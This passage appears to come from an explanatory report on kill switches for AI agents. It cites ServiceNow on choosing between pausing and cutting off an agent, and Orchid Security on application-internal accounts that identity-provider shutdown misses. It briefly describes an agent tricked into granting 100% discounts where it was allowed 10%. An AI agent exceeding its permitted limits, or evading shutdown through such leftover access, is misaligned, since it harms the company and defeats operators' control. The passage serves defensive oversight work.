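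ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company processes, argues that how completely a company shuts down an AI agent should depend on what has gone wrong. In Anthony (2026), *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, ServiceNow vice president Bhakti Pitre gives two examples. If an agent has merely stopped producing results, pausing and investigating it may be enough. If someone has tricked an agent that is allowed to offer customers discounts of up to 10% into giving 100%, the company should cut it off at once. A pause is easier to undo after a false alarm, but it leaves the agent's cookies and tokens valid, so it is the wrong response if someone may have stolen them.

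Pitre also said that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches. Orchid Security, which sells a switch that works inside applications, makes a similar point. According to SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026), Orchid reported that applications had created two-thirds of nonhuman accounts internally, beyond the reach of ordinary identity tools. Orchid profits from that conclusion, and the share will differ between companies. But if the payments agent has even one such account, disabling the agent's identity at the identity provider will not close it. The administrator has to find the account in the application itself.
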